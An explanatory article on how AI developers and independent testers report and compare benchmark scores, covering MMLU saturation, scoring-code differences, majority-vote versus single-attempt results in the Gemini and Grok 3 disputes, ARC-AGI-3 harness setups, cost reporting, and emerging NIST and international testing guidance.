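By mid-2024, developers were reporting MMLU scores of about 88% for several models, without elaborate voting. Stanford HAI now lists MMLU among the tests on which the best systems match or exceed the human level, though that level is still an estimate. It calls the test widely cited, but its chart of current language models uses MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of four. Developers have also moved towards harder tests and give MMLU less prominence in their announcements than they did in 2023.

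One reason is that MMLU no longer separates good models from better ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one point apart on MMLU and nine on the harder MMLU-Pro. Top scores on MMLU-Pro are now close together too. In early 2026 the top 15 models all scored above 87%, led by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 91.2%. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the testing company Artificial Analysis has already replaced MMLU-Pro in its evaluations.

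Researchers call such tests saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem systematically. In slides on that work, the research group behind it, the EvalEval Coalition (2026), defined a saturated test as one where the top models can no longer be told apart statistically and their scores are close to the highest that anyone can achieve. MMLU's flawed questions put the highest achievable score somewhere below 100%.

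Elaborate prompting has also lost some of its value, because developers now train models to reason before they answer. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), a paper by Microsoft researchers, found that o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt on medical questions, even without special prompting. Solved examples in the prompt lowered o1-preview's performance, so the 5-shot procedure, once the common standard, would put such a model at a disadvantage.

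## How developers report comparisons between models

### A warning before the launch

In June 2023, six months before Google announced Gemini, users of a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's model LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face investigated in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* by running eight models through three widely used programs for MMLU. All three programs gave the models the same questions, each preceded by five solved examples.

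| Model | Original MMLU code | Stanford's HELM | EleutherAI's Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower on the Harness, the program behind the leaderboard, than on the other two programs, and Falcon 40B rose from third place to first. GPT-NeoX, which did little better than guessing on the other two, scored seven points higher on the Harness.

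The programs differed slightly in the wording of the prompt, but they also had different ways of deciding which answer the model had chosen:

- The original code compares the probabilities of the four letters and takes the highest.
- HELM takes whatever the model would write next. If that is a word instead of a letter, the answer is wrong, even if the model rated the correct letter above the other three.
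- The Harness, in the version used for the leaderboard, compared the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of a letter and the text after it.

In the earlier question about daps and baps, the model gave C a probability of 35% and D 25%, so the original code would record C. Suppose the model then gives the text "40" 60% after C, and "30" 90% after D. The probability of the whole answer is then 0.35 × 0.6 = 21% for C and 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5% for D, so the Harness would record D.

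Hugging Face concluded that readers can tell almost nothing from the label "MMLU results" about whether two scores are comparable. The same is true of "5-shot", since all the scores in the table are 5-shot. Google and OpenAI each used their own code for the 5-shot scores of Ultra and GPT-4, so differences in the code could explain part of GPT-4's 2.7-point lead on those scores.

Contributors to the Harness soon changed it to score MMLU in the original way. Shared code removes one source of mismatch, but in 2024 Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that small changes to tests like MMLU, such as reordering the options, could alter how models ranked. Also in 2024, Mai and Liang published every raw prompt and answer from their Stanford retests, so readers can trace a disputed score to individual questions.

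### Google's later methods notes

In its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, Google sometimes avoided mismatched comparisons by leaving rivals out. *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, a long commentary on Google's report, complained that some results were hard to judge because they had no figures for GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude Opus. It still presumed that Google was "at heart playing fair", since outsiders could easily run most of the usual tests.

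The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports every Gemini score from a single attempt, without majority voting, unless the table states otherwise. It also lists the exact name of each model on Google's public service, so outsiders could test the same versions, which they could not do with Ultra in December 2023.

The Gemini Team also stopped comparing its own scores from elaborate methods with rivals' scores from simple ones. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, it reported single and multiple attempts in separate rows. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.6% with a single attempt and 67.2% with multiple attempts, while Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% with a single attempt. If Google had compared Gemini's multiple-attempt score with Claude's single-attempt score, mixing methods as it had with Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU, Gemini would have appeared to trail by 5.3 points instead of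 12.9.

Most of the scores for rival models still came from the companies that developed them. The Gemini Team warned that the SWE-bench figures "aren't directly comparable", because each company had used different software around its model. For audio and video, the team tested OpenAI's models itself with the same prompts and inputs.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* (February 2026), a two-page note on methods, follows the same pattern. Gemini's scores come from a single attempt by default, and most rivals' scores are those their developers reported for the highest reasoning setting that had a score. Where no published score existed, Google DeepMind ran the rival models itself. It explains that it left out Claude Opus 4.6 on two olympiads because the model returned empty responses, and GPT-5.2 on a programming test because of repeated timeouts.

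Google DeepMind used Gemini to mark answers in physics and chemistry, including some from rival models. This is a weakness because a model may give higher marks to answers written in its own style. The company used independent experts for the mathematics olympiad.

The note has one exception to the single-attempt rule, a physics benchmark on which Google DeepMind reported "pass@8" scores. Under the usual definition, a model passes a question if any of its eight attempts is correct, which is much more lenient than a majority vote. On a four-option test like MMLU, random guessing would score 1 − 0.75⁸ by this measure, or about 90%, the same as Ultra's headline result. The comparison is fair because Google DeepMind used pass@8 for every model, but the scores aren't comparable with single-attempt ones.

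### The Grok 3 dispute

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI drew the same criticism that Google had faced in 2023. *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that xAI's new reasoning model had scored 93.3% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The term cons@64, in which "cons" is short for consensus, means a majority vote among 64 samples.

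An OpenAI employee objected that people were comparing this figure with a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the numbers:

| Model on AIME 2025 | Single attempt | Vote over 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.6% | not given |

Grok 3 was 6.7 points ahead in the mixed comparison and 9.3 points behind when both models had one attempt. The exam has only 30 questions across its two papers, so the 6.7-point lead is a difference of two questions.

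Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company was following OpenAI's own practice. Tech Edition (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had mostly compared its own models with one another. Such comparisons don't make a competitor look worse, but they can still exaggerate a company's progress. Babuschkin's reply shows that OpenAI was in a poor position to complain, but not that xAI's comparison was sound.

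xAI had a better defence available. It named the voting method in the same sentence as the 93.3%, and it published the single-attempt scores in the announcement. Google's launch post for Gemini had no single-attempt score for Ultra. What xAI lacked was a voting score for o3-mini, which might also have risen. Tech Edition reported that an independent researcher later made a chart with nearly every model at cons@64.

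A few months later, the Gemini Team included Grok 3 in its table for *Gemini 2.5*. The row labelled "single attempt" used Grok 3's 77.3% score, beside 88.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The single-attempt rule favoured Google here, but the same rule showed Google behind on SWE-bench.

### Why identical prompts are no longer enough

In 2023 a tester could compare two models fairly well by giving them the same prompt and taking one answer from each. Reasoning models have made this harder because they write out their own reasoning before they answer. One model may do many times more computation than the other even when the prompt and the number of answers are the same.

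*From Medprompt to o1*, a paper by researchers mostly at Microsoft and one at OpenAI, measured how prompting affected OpenAI's o1-preview. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, the model scored 96.0% without solved examples. GPT-4 Turbo had needed the full Medprompt method to reach 90.2%. Adding five solved examples significantly lowered o1-preview's MedQA score. Across all the medical tests, solved examples made little difference or lowered scores.

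Identical 5-shot prompts would therefore handicap o1-preview, and leaving out the examples would tend to handicap GPT-4 instead.

When asked to think for longer, o1-preview produced more hidden reasoning, and its accuracy tended to rise. With or without that instruction, each answer still counts as one attempt. Majority voting still helped on every test, so the gap between single-attempt and voting scores remained in reasoning models.

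*Gemini 2.5* describes the first version of Google's Deep Think as producing several hypotheses in parallel and criticising them before settling on an answer. In 2023, Google's testers had to sample Ultra 32 times and combine the results themselves. If Gemini 3 Deep Think works like its predecessor, it does something similar internally, and Google DeepMind can accurately label the result "pass@1", meaning a single attempt.

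### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The software around a model can matter even more than its prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The nonprofit ARC Prize tests models on it with two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company's models and lets each model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the "provider adapter", uses features that the developer built for its own model. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

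OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that it needed the provider adapter to do so. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

The choice of setup also changes which model leads. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% with the standard setup, almost nine points above GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 leads with 100% to Fable 5.2's 97.72%, which presumably also comes from an adapted setup. Ultra and GPT-4 similarly swapped places on MMLU when Google changed the method.

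ARC Prize published a fuller breakdown for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (approx.) | Adapter cost (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
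| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, the model beat its own best standard score by 34 points. The adapter was also cheaper at every level because it let the model reuse earlier work. Google's and xAI's voting methods, by contrast, raised scores by generating many more answers.

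OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the higher figure, saying that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Journalists then compared this with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though only the 7.8% came from the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that the outlet's own launch coverage had made this mistake. The mismatched comparison was misleading and also unnecessary, since the improvement on the standard setup was still enormous, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

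Readers can make the same error with ARC Prize's own list of results. Its single column for ARC-AGI-3 includes both GPT-5.6's 7.78% from the standard setup and GPT-6's 99.95% from the adapter. ARC Prize commits in its testing policy to reporting the two kinds of result separately and labeling each clearly, and it did so in its post on GPT-6 Astra.

The comparison with people also depended on the setup. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than this median on 96% of levels, but it did so with the adapter. This human baseline is much more reliable than MMLU's because real people took the test. Leaving out those who failed a level probably makes the baseline somewhat harder to beat.

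### Fixed settings or best settings

The case for fixed settings is that they stop developers from tuning the test to suit their own model. When every model uses the same setup, a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models, and outsiders can repeat the test without a company's private tools. After OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its own settings in July 2026, ARC Prize said that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

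OpenAI responded in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that commercial developers adapt their software to each model's features and quirks. A test that discards a model's reasoning after every move may therefore be a poor measure of how well the model works in a real product. A shared setup can also favour one company by accident. The Decoder described a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features Claude's connection had.

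Comparing models at their best settings can also be unfair, because developers know their own models best and have more reason to improve their scores. Microsoft, for example, took less than a week to find a method that suited GPT-4 better than Google's did. A fair comparison requires either each developer to tune its own model or a neutral tester to tune them all.

It also needs a price, because a model can often gain accuracy by using more computation. *From Medprompt to o1* gives approximate costs for running all of MedQA:

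| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with solved examples | 88% | $5 |
| GPT-4o with Medprompt | 92% | $50 |
| o1-preview, vote over five runs | 96% | $500 |

Each four-point gain multiplied the cost per question by ten. A hospital might pay about 35 cents more per question for the last four points, but a company with millions of routine queries might not. Without the cost column, the highest-scoring option would seem like the obvious choice.

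Prices are an imperfect measure of computation because companies set them and can change them. But outsiders can check them more easily than a developer's internal costs, so ARC Prize uses public retail prices. Its policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, although every GPT-6 Astra run in the table above cost more.

ARC Prize now publishes scores at both fixed settings and best settings. Fixed settings are better for ranking models under shared conditions, while best settings, reported with the cost, are more useful to someone choosing a product.

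### Current standards

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the guide covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until the end of March, and Princeton University researchers urged the agency to treat reliability as a goal in its own right because accuracy alone is not enough.

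The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, published more detailed advice in July 2026. Its *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and recommends that testers always mark models' answers in the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on the purpose of the test, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model can do.

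Under this guidance, testers should also:

- choose their settings on different questions from those used for the final score;
- record how they combined several attempts into one result;
- report the reasoning effort;
- give a margin of error;
- keep full logs, including prompts, answers and the model version.

Google's launch chart gave no margin of error and did not explain how Google had combined Ultra's 32 attempts into one answer. The technical report explains the method, which the Gemini Team tuned on separate questions, but does not state the thresholds the team chose.

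The guidance is not binding. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote it for outside testers, not for developers' marketing departments, and excluded the interpretation of results from its scope. It mentions one stricter document, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Signing the code is voluntary, and the requirement is in its chapter on safety and security, so it is aimed at tests for serious risks, not at product charts.

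NIST AI 800-3 is the closest thing to a standard on uncertainty for research reports, though it is also advisory. In it, NIST applied a statistical model to 22 language models' results on three tests and found that this approach often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Google's chart would also have fallen short of this advice, because it gave no uncertainty for a 0.24-point lead over human experts.

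Without binding rules, practice varies by company and launch. The blog post *The table was honest* (Onyx Digital Intelligence, 2026) describes xAI's August 2026 table for Grok 4.6 as unusually candid. xAI stated in a footnote that it had used the best self-reported or public score for each rival. Rivals had the top score on seven of the ten tests. The scores still came from different testers, but xAI's rule favored rivals when their reported scores differed. By contrast, Google had two scores for GPT-4 in 2023 and used the lower one.

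NIST has also begun testing models itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme from July 2026 that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.
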